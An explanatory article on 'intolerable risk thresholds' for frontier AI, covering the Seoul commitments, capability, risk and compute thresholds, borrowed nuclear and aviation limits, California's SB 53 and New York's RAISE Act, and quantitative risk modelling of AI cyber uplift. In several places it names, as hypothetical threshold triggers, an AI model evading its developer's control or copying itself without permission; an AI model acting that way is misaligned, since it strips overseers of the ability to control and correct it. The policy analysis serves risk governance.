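# Intolerable risk thresholds for frontier AI

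## What an intolerable risk threshold is

An intolerable risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, beyond which the risk from an artificial intelligence (AI) model is unacceptable unless adequate safeguards are in place. The term applies to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that roughly match or exceed the capabilities of the best existing models. Many developers of these models publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out their thresholds and what they will do when they reach them. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its users, restricting access, or protecting the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft.

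Developers set the threshold early because a company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to judge the risk tolerable. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, similarly argues in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that without predefined thresholds, safety decisions tend to become ad hoc, and that protections against threats such as biological weapons can take a long time to prepare.

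### The Seoul commitments

The wording comes from the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting co-chaired by South Korea and the United Kingdom. On 21 May 2024 the two governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI of France, Naver of South Korea and Zhipu.ai of China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, as reproduced by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents).

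A model with a dangerous ability can still be tolerable if safeguards reduce the risk enough, so the companies promised to judge the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with safeguards in place. They would continue to develop and deploy a model only if they assessed that risk as below the threshold. If no safeguard could bring the risk below the threshold, they would not develop or deploy the model.

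The companies also agreed to monitor how close a model comes to a threshold, to explain how they chose each one, and to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. They accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But the commitments contain no numbers, and companies could define a threshold using any combination of model capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards and the setting in which people use the model. Two years later, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies had set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification, often relying on private tests that outsiders cannot check.

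On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risk would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations", and they hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. They suggested that a model might cross such a threshold if it meaningfully helped non-state groups obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it evaded human oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission.

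The ministers wrote "severe" where the companies wrote "intolerable". Severity describes how bad a harm would be, whereas calling a risk intolerable means deciding how much of it people should have to accept, which evidence alone cannot settle. Experts gathered by the UK AI Security Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) at the French summit acknowledged that setting a threshold means deciding "how safe is safe enough?" and therefore rests on value judgements, which a precise-looking probability can hide. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the OECD's account of the meeting, listed as open questions how to measure thresholds and what to do when a model crosses one.

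Twelve developers have published a safety framework since Seoul, according to *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how developers alter these documents. The research organisation METR also listed twelve in the December 2025 version of its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Ten of METR's twelve were among the original 16 signatories. The six signatories not on the list are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Neither did DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, which were not among the 16. Publication is no longer purely voluntary, because California law requires large developers to publish a framework. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose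 AI must maintain one and send each update to the EU's AI Office.

### Four kinds of line

In this field, risk means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people amounts to ten expected deaths a year, and so does a one-in-ten yearly chance of an accident that kills 100.

A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. A hypothetical example is that a model must not add more than a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Aviation and nuclear regulators use limits of this kind, and no other type of threshold is tied so directly to what people care about. AI developers mostly avoid them, and safety frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The usual explanation is that the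 estimates would be poor, because there is little history of AI disasters to draw on and a general-purpose model can cause harm in ways that nobody has thought to model.

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. One example from the Frontier Model Forum is a model that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Capability thresholds are attractive largely because testers can check for such an ability before release, and nine of the twelve policies in METR's survey contain them. But the ability is only a proxy for harm, which also depends on who gets access to the model and what else they need to carry out an attack.

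A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, such as 10^25 arithmetic operations, above which a rule applies to a model. The reasoning is that larger training runs have so far tended to produce more capable models, and a developer knows the size of a run without testing anything. The EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, used compute to pick out models for closer attention. But better training methods can produce a dangerous model with less computation, and a huge model may be harmless. Experts who answered the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) disagreed about how useful compute thresholds are, but widely agreed that they should not be the only basis for deciding whether a risk is unacceptable.

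A red line marks a capability or behaviour as unacceptable whatever the safeguards, while a threshold leaves room for better safeguards to make it acceptable. "No AI system may copy itself to outside computers without human permission" would be a red line if no amount of monitoring could justify an exception. More than 300 prominent figures have signed a call, cited in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), for a binding international agreement on AI red lines by the end of 2026. People also use the term loosely. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* applied it to the ministers' thresholds, which are not strictly red lines because they depend on what happens "absent appropriate mitigations".

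"Capability threshold" has two uses. Some people mean the capability alone. In the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that METR surveyed, a "Capability Threshold" marked the point at which protections had to improve, and a separate list of "Required Safeguards" set the standard they had to reach. Others mean the capability together with the safeguards it calls for. The OECD account uses the term this way, though it acknowledges that no definition is universally accepted. If a company has the safeguards ready when its model reaches the capability, it can still sell the model. The model has crossed the threshold in the first sense, but in the second sense the company has arguably met the threshold's terms. News that a model has "crossed a capability threshold" is therefore only about what the model can do, and does not establish that the risk is intolerable, because that depends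 on the safeguards.

The types also overlap in practice. Google DeepMind builds its framework around "Critical Capability Levels", but it defines its cyberattack threshold by additional expected harm, while OpenAI defines its threshold by what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold.

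### The five parts of a threshold

A working threshold of any type needs five parts: a specified harm, a limit on that harm, a measurable proxy for it, a test, and a response. A flood warning, for example, has all five. Published thresholds for frontier AI often leave one or more of them unstated.

Suppose the council of a river town is deciding which harm its flood warning is for. It chooses people being trapped in flooded homes and leaves out ruined crops and damp cellars. It then sets a limit, deciding that the town can live with a one-in-a-hundred chance, in any year, that water enters homes with people still inside. That limit is a political decision, and a poorer or more cautious town might choose a different one.

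Engineers can't directly measure the yearly probability that a river will flood, so they look for something they can measure. In past floods, when the water at an upstream gauge passed four metres, it usually reached the lowest street about six hours later, so they use four metres at the gauge as the stand-in. The test is a sensor that takes a reading every fifteen minutes, plus a rule that two high readings in a row count as a crossing, since a floating log could cause a single high reading. The response, agreed long before the rain starts, is to sound a siren, close the floodgates and evacuate the lowest streets.

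Each part can fail even when the others work. If a developer builds houses on the low bank, four metres of water will do more harm than the council had in mind when it set the mark, even if the sensor is accurate. If mud clogs the sensor, the water can pass four metres without anybody noticing. If the town's only road out floods before the siren sounds, the siren does little good. Once the town builds a flood wall, four metres may be quite safe, and the council has to decide whether to raise the mark or keep it as a signal to check the wall. In much the same way, "capability threshold" can mean either the level at which a model is unsafe despite its safeguards or the level at which its safeguards need checking.

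An AI threshold for biological weapons would follow the same order. The harm might be deaths from the deliberate release of a pathogen, and the limit a maximum acceptable probability of such an attack. The stand-in would be the model's ability to guide someone without expert training through the work. Testers would measure that ability, and the developer would respond to a bad result by adding safeguards or withholding the model. But the developer has no equivalent of the flood records that let the engineers link four metres to water in the lowest street. At the French summit, several participants described this step, translating between a risk threshold and a capability threshold, as particularly difficult.

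Most developers have started by setting capability thresholds rather than defining the limit itself. A typical capability threshold names an ability and the safeguards it calls for, but describes the limit only with a word such as "severe". Testers can work with that, but outsiders have no stated limit against which to check whether the developer drew the line in the right place. Developers' commitments to act at the limit have also been less firm than they appeared in Seoul. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, judged that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own as they approached their red lines.

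### Which risks count as intolerable

The Seoul commitments cover "severe risks" but do not list them. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) filled this gap with a deliberately broad definition in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. They define intolerable risks as risks of severe harm to public safety or human rights, of inequality, of economic loss, or of "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". The harm may come from deliberate misuse or a system failure, or it may be the unintended result of a chain of events or of several failures that cascade or coincide.

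They selected eight categories of risk, which overlap and do not claim to be complete:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- model autonomy, meaning loss of human oversight
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception
- toxicity, including sexual images of children and intimate images shared without consent
- discrimination
- socioeconomic disruption

The list was narrower in a first draft from November 2024, which covered only capabilities that malicious people could exploit. Feedback on the draft, much of it from a workshop that December with people from universities, companies, civil society and government, persuaded Raman and colleagues to widen it. They reasoned that the most likely insidious harm from AI is cumulative. Many systems, each making decisions in some important area of life, could together discriminate against large numbers of people or deepen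 existing inequalities. The definition therefore includes slow damage to a society, such as the decay of democratic norms, as well as single catastrophes.

Developers have mostly limited their policies to catastrophic risks. METR found that the policies most often covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A few also cover other harms. Google DeepMind's framework includes harmful manipulation, NVIDIA's includes persuasion and unlawful discrimination on a large scale, and Cohere's includes illegal discriminatory outcomes.

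The Berkeley definition is probably the better guide to what people would refuse to tolerate, but its breadth makes the remaining parts of a threshold harder to specify. An "unwelcome" change in a society's values can't be counted the way deaths can, and someone has to decide to whom it is unwelcome, which is one reason researchers dispute whether thresholds should cover such harms at all. Raman and colleagues recommend thresholds for some outcomes in their categories, but they offer no standard scale of severity or definitive estimates of likelihood, and they say explicitly that they are not drawing red lines. They ask for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", set with a margin of safety because the underlying estimates will be uncertain.

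## Limits stated as probability and severity of harm

AI developers usually describe the limit on harm with a word such as "severe". Aviation and nuclear regulators use numbers. Under US aviation guidance, a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) collected limits of this kind in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a study of what AI companies and regulators could borrow from older industries. (The OECD's account of the French summit has the same title.)

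If a type of airliner flies 50 million hours a year in total, a failure right at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour would happen about once in 20 years. Engineers can't run test flights for a billion hours, so they calculate the figure from the failure rates of individual parts and the chance that the backups fail too.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation has two limits on the risk that a plant poses to a member of the public. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Among 10,000 people, a risk at the upper limit would cause about one death a year, and a risk at the lower limit about one a century.

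### As low as reasonably practicable

A risk between the two limits must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator has to keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Suppose a second cooling pump would prevent harm valued at £1 million and would cost £1.5 million. The pump would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the operator would probably have to install it, because the cost exceeds the benefit but not grossly. If the pump cost £100 million, the operator could refuse.

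The principle comes from the UK's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, and it has since spread to American nuclear plants, aerospace and international shipping. It may keep companies reducing risk even after they have met the upper limit. Critics cited by Koessler and colleagues say it is vague, encourages excessive caution and holds back innovation.

The Seoul commitments set only one limit, between tolerable and intolerable risk. A developer whose model falls just below that limit has met the commitment, and the limit gives it no reason to spend more on safety. If there were a second, lower limit, a developer whose model fell between the two would still have to show that further safeguards were not worth their cost.

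### Where the numbers come from

Regulators have mostly copied their limits from one another, and many have ended up with the same one, a 1 in a million chance per year of an individual's death. Some looked instead at the risks people already accept in activities like driving. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor at the time.

Maritime regulators have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis, which is rare. They used aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, to estimate how much benefit society needs in return for the risk of one death. They measured the benefit by company revenue and applied the same ratio to shipping. This method would suit AI badly because many of the benefits people hope for, such as basic scientific advances, may never show up in a company's revenue.

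A numerical limit also needs to specify which risks it covers. The US aerospace industry once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). It later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which is about the same total. Similarly, an AI developer that sets separate limits for biological attacks and cyberattacks should make each one stricter than it would make a single limit covering all risks.

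A risk limit also depends on the area and period it covers. The US nuclear limit on individual risk covers people within one mile of a plant, but an attacker could use an AI model anywhere in the world. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a period of 12 months might fit the way companies plan, but they note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so the harm would fall outside that period.

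Where a danger already exists without AI, risk thresholds would usually limit the increase that the model causes, measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But it is unclear whether the baseline for measuring that increase should include AI systems that competitors have released or will soon release. If it does, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

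### Accidents that kill many people

A limit on each person's risk does not account for how many people a single event could kill. If 1,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of dying because of it, the plant might kill one of them every thousand years on average, or all of them at once every million years. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, but most people would probably consider the second worse. Many regulators therefore set a separate limit on "societal risk", the risk that a single event kills a group of people.

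Regulators often draw a limit on the probability and severity of harm as a line on a frequency-number diagram. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people. The line slopes downwards because worse accidents have to be rarer. In the simplest version, F × N stays constant, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. A regulator who is especially worried about large disasters can draw a steeper line. If F × N² stays constant, an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times as rare.

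The UK's Health and Safety Executive proposed one point on such a line in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). It suggested that an accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The simplest line through that point lowers the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths, so it would allow an accident that kills 500 or more people once in 50,000 years.

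Regulators disagree much more about large accidents than about individual deaths. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, according to a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues. The UK's Health and Safety Commission, which set limits for transporting dangerous substances, treated 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. Switzerland's Federal Office for the Environment, which sets limits for fixed installations and tunnels, treats even 1 in a billion as unacceptable, though that is a thousand times lower than the probability the UK accepted. An AI regulator who wanted to borrow a limit for mass deaths would therefore have to choose between very different limits.

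### The numbers in American AI law

California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, also uses a threshold of 50 people but doesn't specify a frequency. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, AGORA archive).

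The harm has to come from a single incident, and the model has to have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Information that a model gives out doesn't count if people could find it in much the same form from other public sources.

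SB 53's threshold only partly resembles the British one. The Health and Safety Executive's criterion counts deaths, whereas SB 53 also counts serious injuries, so an incident that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody would qualify. In its findings at the start of SB 53, the legislature gives no reason for choosing 50. More importantly, the British criterion sets a limit only because it includes a probability, whereas SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk. One developer could consider a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack immaterial while another considered it alarming, and the definition would not settle which was right.

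SB 53 also doesn't forbid a model that poses a catastrophic risk. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion therefore determine which disasters the framework must address, but the developer decides how much risk of such a disaster is too much. California's Department of Technology must review several of the law's definitions every year, but not its definition of "catastrophic risk".

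New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) bill used different figures. It covered events that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused at least $1 billion in damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which is a narrower standard than California's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For example, a disaster with a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening can be foreseeable without being probable.

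New York then amended its law to bring it closer to California's, and enforcement will begin in January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same figures as SB 53 and the same "foreseeable and material risk". It does not count a fall in the value of shares as damage. Without that rule, a $1 billion fall in a company's market value after bad news about a model could arguably count as a catastrophe.

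Other legislators have taken a similar approach. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists Illinois' SB 315 alongside the California and New York measures as part of an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks. *The Great American AI Act*, a June 2026 discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, repeats both "foreseeable and material risk" and "more than 50 people".

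Anthropic's draft federal bill would give the figures a stronger role. Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that the company had shown the draft privately to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model.

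Either kind of harm is enough under the bill, according to CNA and the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If the bill required both, the government could not block a model that helped someone release a pathogen if the attack killed 200 people but damaged little property. In November, Baker Botts still described the text as an early, private draft. It also noted that none of the incidents recently disclosed by the leading AI companies had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

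"Imminent" adds a condition about the harm's timing but still gives no probability. The wording also seems narrower than Anthropic's policy proposals from four months earlier. In *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition in line with SB 53 and listed as one enforcement option an agency that could act when an assessment found "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". A model that could help a group build a weapon over several years might pose a significant risk without posing an imminent one.

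The figures are already in use outside the law. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center define a major AI-enabled terrorist event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. One of them, Stephen Casper, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that they took the thresholds from frontier AI laws. The figure of 50 may be becoming a convention through copying, much as 1 in a million did.

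### The case for stating a risk threshold

Koessler and colleagues think AI companies or regulators should add the missing probability, mainly because a risk threshold is about the harm itself. A company that relies on a capability threshold may restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless, or miss one that turns out to be dangerous. A limit on expected deaths avoids these particular errors.

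Stating limits as probability and severity of harm also puts different dangers on the same scale. Suppose a company's threshold for biological weapons leaves a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, while its threshold for cyberattacks leaves a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of an equally deadly one. The company is probably spending too little on biological safeguards relative to cyber ones, but it wouldn't notice if it had written both thresholds as lists of abilities. Koessler and colleagues concede that the company could get this benefit by estimating the risks without committing to a limit. But an estimate is easy to ignore unless a limit ties it to a decision, and a company that sets the limit beforehand can't easily change it to suit a finished model.

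A risk threshold also spares regulators from specifying particular safeguards, which could soon be out of date in a field that changes this quickly. They can set the limit and leave companies to find the cheapest way of meeting it. But regulators would need a lot of expertise to check whether a company's estimates were sound, and they might have to produce their own.

### The case against

The main objection is still that the estimates would be poor. With so few past incidents, they would rest mostly on modelling and expert judgement. Researchers also don't understand well how AI systems work or why they fail. The relevant facts are split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence about who might want to attack and where society is vulnerable.

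In the Breakthrough Journal in 2026, two writers with long experience of debates about nuclear power and climate change also urged readers to examine the assumptions and mathematics behind "seemingly precise" claims about catastrophe. Their reason was that new risks usually look more like old ones than people acknowledge. They were criticising alarming estimates, but the same caution applies to reassuring ones, since a company that puts a risk at 1 in 50,000 may have no better grounds for its figure than a campaigner who puts it at 1 in 5.

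Companies also have a reason to prefer low estimates of risk. A limit fixed in advance stops a company from changing how much risk it accepts, but the company can still bias its estimate downward. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and plausible estimates run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the company can make a credible case for an estimate below the limit.

Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could verify the estimates or require companies to use outside assessors. They also suggest splitting up the estimate. Separate assessors could estimate how much a model helps with each stage of a biological attack, from the idea, through acquiring and growing the agent, to formulating and releasing it. No assessor would control the overall answer. This would help only if the assessors were independent, because their biases would multiply. If each of five assessors understated the probability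 of success at one stage by half, the combined estimate would be 1/32 of the correct figure.

Another objection is that a general-purpose model, like electricity, has so many uses that its maker can't foresee or take responsibility for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts already deal with this problem, since being a cause of some harm is not enough to make a person liable. Regulators could likewise specify which effects count. They think the case for a limit is especially strong where a single event could do great harm and no downstream company could be held accountable.

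People will still disagree about how much a life is worth and how cautious to be when the evidence is thin. Companies already answer both questions implicitly whenever they release a model, which seems a good reason to debate them in public. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate people to settle these questions.

They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve. Companies would use them mainly to help choose capability thresholds. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but the number alone wouldn't stop a release.

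The objection that estimates are unreliable seems strong enough to rule out an automatic stop. It is a weaker argument against stating a limit at all, because even a rough estimate can sometimes show whether a model exceeds the limit. If plausible estimates of the risk run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 a year, the model is clearly over a limit of 1 in a million and under a limit of 1 in 100. The uncertainty matters only when the limit falls within the range of estimates, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it does unless the limit is stated.

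### Is AI too new for a numerical limit?

At the French summit, some participants doubted that thresholds for AI could be modelled on those for aviation and nuclear power, because frontier models are new, keep changing and have little history of accidents. According to the OECD, others replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed its thresholds.

The reply is right about when to start the discussion. People can decide how much risk they will accept before they know how large the risk is, just as a family can set a house budget before seeing prices. The reply is less convincing about measurement. Early reactors had no long accident record, but engineers could break a possible accident into failures of pumps, valves and power supplies, and measure many of them separately. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for an AI model. Unlike equipment failures, many of the harms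 that worry governments also depend on people who will look for ways around the safeguards.

The American nuclear safety goals that Koessler and colleagues cite date from 1983, about 25 years after the country's first commercial reactors started up. The comparison with nuclear power also leaves open the objection about general-purpose technology, because a power reactor has one main use.

AI developers have so far mostly stated their limits in words, and the American laws described above don't set a numerical probability either. Google came closer than most in 2018, when it promised to proceed with an AI application with a material risk of harm only if the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks. Koessler and colleagues count this as a risk threshold, though "a very vague one".

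## From a limit on harm to a measurable property of a model

A limit on expected deaths concerns what happens after a model is released, but tests before release only measure the model itself. Developers therefore need an argument that connects the capability they test to the harm.

### The indirect method

Koessler and colleagues describe how to derive a capability threshold from a limit on harm. A company or regulator first sets the limit. It then builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to the harm, with estimates where possible. The risk model shows roughly how capable an AI model would have to be for the expected harm to pass the limit, and that level becomes the capability threshold. Finally, the company works out which safeguards would bring the harm back below the limit, and requires them for any model that reaches the threshold.

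They call this an indirect use of a risk threshold, because the people deciding whether to release a model compare its test results with the capability threshold instead of making a new estimate of deaths each time. American nuclear regulators similarly use their safety goals to judge whether power plants need a new safety requirement.

A complete risk model would include every path from the AI model to the harm. Nobody can list them all for a general-purpose technology, so Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a few important scenarios. In 2024, companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. Neglecting likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for instance if the people who would misuse the model can't get access to it.

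### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that groups make five attempts a year to release a pathogen, that each successful attack kills 10,000 people, and that a regulator will accept at most 100 extra expected deaths a year from one AI model. If the model makes each attempt more likely to succeed and changes nothing else, then:

extra deaths a year = attempts a year × rise in success probability × deaths per success

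The largest acceptable rise in the success rate is therefore 100 ÷ (5 × 10,000) = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. If 1% of attempts succeed without the model, no more than 1.2% may succeed with it.

Changing any one input tenfold changes the answer tenfold:

| Input changed | Allowed rise if the input is ten times lower | Allowed rise if the input is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year (5) | 2 percentage points | 0.02 percentage points |
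| Deaths per success (10,000) | 2 percentage points | 0.02 percentage points |
| Limit on extra deaths (100) | 0.02 percentage points | 2 percentage points |

The regulator chooses the limit but has to estimate the number of attempts and the deaths per success, and could get both wrong. If both true figures were ten times the estimates, the allowed rise would be 0.002 percentage points. If both were a tenth of the estimates, it would be 20 percentage points, 10,000 times as much. A model barely more useful than a search engine might exceed the 0.002-point threshold, while the 20-point threshold would allow a model that raised an attacker's chance of success from 1% to about one in five.

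The model might also attract new attackers. A sixth attempt each year, with even a 1% chance of success, would add 100 expected deaths and use up the whole limit, even if the model made no attack more likely to succeed. The risk models that Anterola and colleagues use account for this. They estimate the number of attacks, the probability of success and the harm per success with and without AI, then take the difference between the two totals.

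The same arithmetic shows how effective the safeguards must be. If a model without safeguards would raise the probability of success by one percentage point, that would mean 500 extra deaths a year, and the safeguards would have to prevent at least 80% of them.

The form of release also matters, because a capability threshold that is strict enough for one kind of release may be too lenient for another. Anterola and colleagues multiply the expected harm by a factor that is 1 when the public can use a model through its developer's servers. The factor is lower if the developer restricts access to trusted users, and it can be higher if the developer publishes the weights, because people can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. If publishing the weights doubled the harm in the invented example, the allowed rise would fall to 0.1 percentage points.

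Testers still can't measure a rise of 0.2 percentage points in the success rate of real attacks, and a trial with volunteers would need to be enormous to detect a difference that small. Someone therefore has to estimate an attacker's chances from the model's score on a practical test.

### What risk models can do so far

SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, has tried to make this link for cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models, each for a different kind of attack. They estimated how many attackers there are, how often each tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a successful attempt does. They first made these estimates for attackers with little or no help from AI, using threat reports and past cases.

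To estimate the effect of AI, SaferAI used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Experts estimated how much a model that could solve a particular task would help an attacker at each stage, then did the same for harder tasks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes SaferAI's general approach, in which experts estimate alone, discuss their answers and then estimate again. A computer repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the yearly damage.

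The risk models multiply the probabilities of success at each necessary step, since an attack fails if any step fails. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, about 3% of attempts succeed. If AI raises each chance to 60%, nearly 8% succeed. A developer that tested only one of these skills would see a modest improvement, even though attacks would succeed two and a half times as often.

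The work takes a lot of experts' time. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. A full set of answers for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate the experts, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values.

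In the ransomware scenario, the AI's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, so the results for the other scenarios may be too low. The human experts also disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, and more so about quantities as the benchmark tasks got harder. This makes it harder to set a threshold, because the models most likely to cross it are those that can do the hardest tasks.

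In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models available in 2025 increased the expected damage. No single factor explained most of the increase, and AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. One reason for caution is that neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people into giving an attacker access).

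The baseline can be just as uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that increased this total by 0.2% would add $1 billion of damage a year on the central estimate, but $200 million at the low end and $2 billion at the high end. Anyone using $1 billion as a yearly limit could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, depending on the baseline they chose. Anterola and colleagues take the $1 billion benchmark from California's SB 53, although they note that the law counts property damage from a single incident, not a yearly total.

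They also chose many of their other inputs themselves, as illustrations. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support a numerical threshold. For the automation of AI research, which could lead to harm in many ways, they gave up on estimating expected harm. They propose instead measuring the normal pace of AI progress and checking whether a new model breaks the trend.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a September 2026 paper from a workshop of 22 experts, describes current threshold definitions as "largely qualitative" or based on capabilities. A phrase such as "meaningful uplift" identifies a real concern about biological weapons, but it is too imprecise for a regulator to enforce consistently. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and the paper found no consensus on what would qualify.

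Risk models cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm, so workshop participants thought many of the resulting estimates were lower bounds. But a threshold needs an upper bound to show that a model is safe enough. Small changes in the assumptions can also change the estimates a lot. Researchers can't check a whole risk model against outcomes because there have been no AI catastrophes, but they can check some of its estimates against uplift studies, which measure how much an AI model improves people's performance at a task.

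Adding detail to a risk model won't necessarily improve it. Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, but an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Five inputs form ten pairs that might be related in this way, and ten inputs form 45. Participants were sceptical that the available data could justify such complexity, and increasingly favoured comparing several risk models. Two risk models might give very different figures for yearly damage, but the same safeguard might still reduce it most in both. For now, risk models seem better suited to choosing between safeguards than to setting an exact threshold.

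### Training compute as a filter

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would reach that total in about 12 days.

A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold has to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but can still release it. Koessler and colleagues think compute should serve only as a filter of this kind, because it is a rough guide to capability, which is a rough guide to risk.

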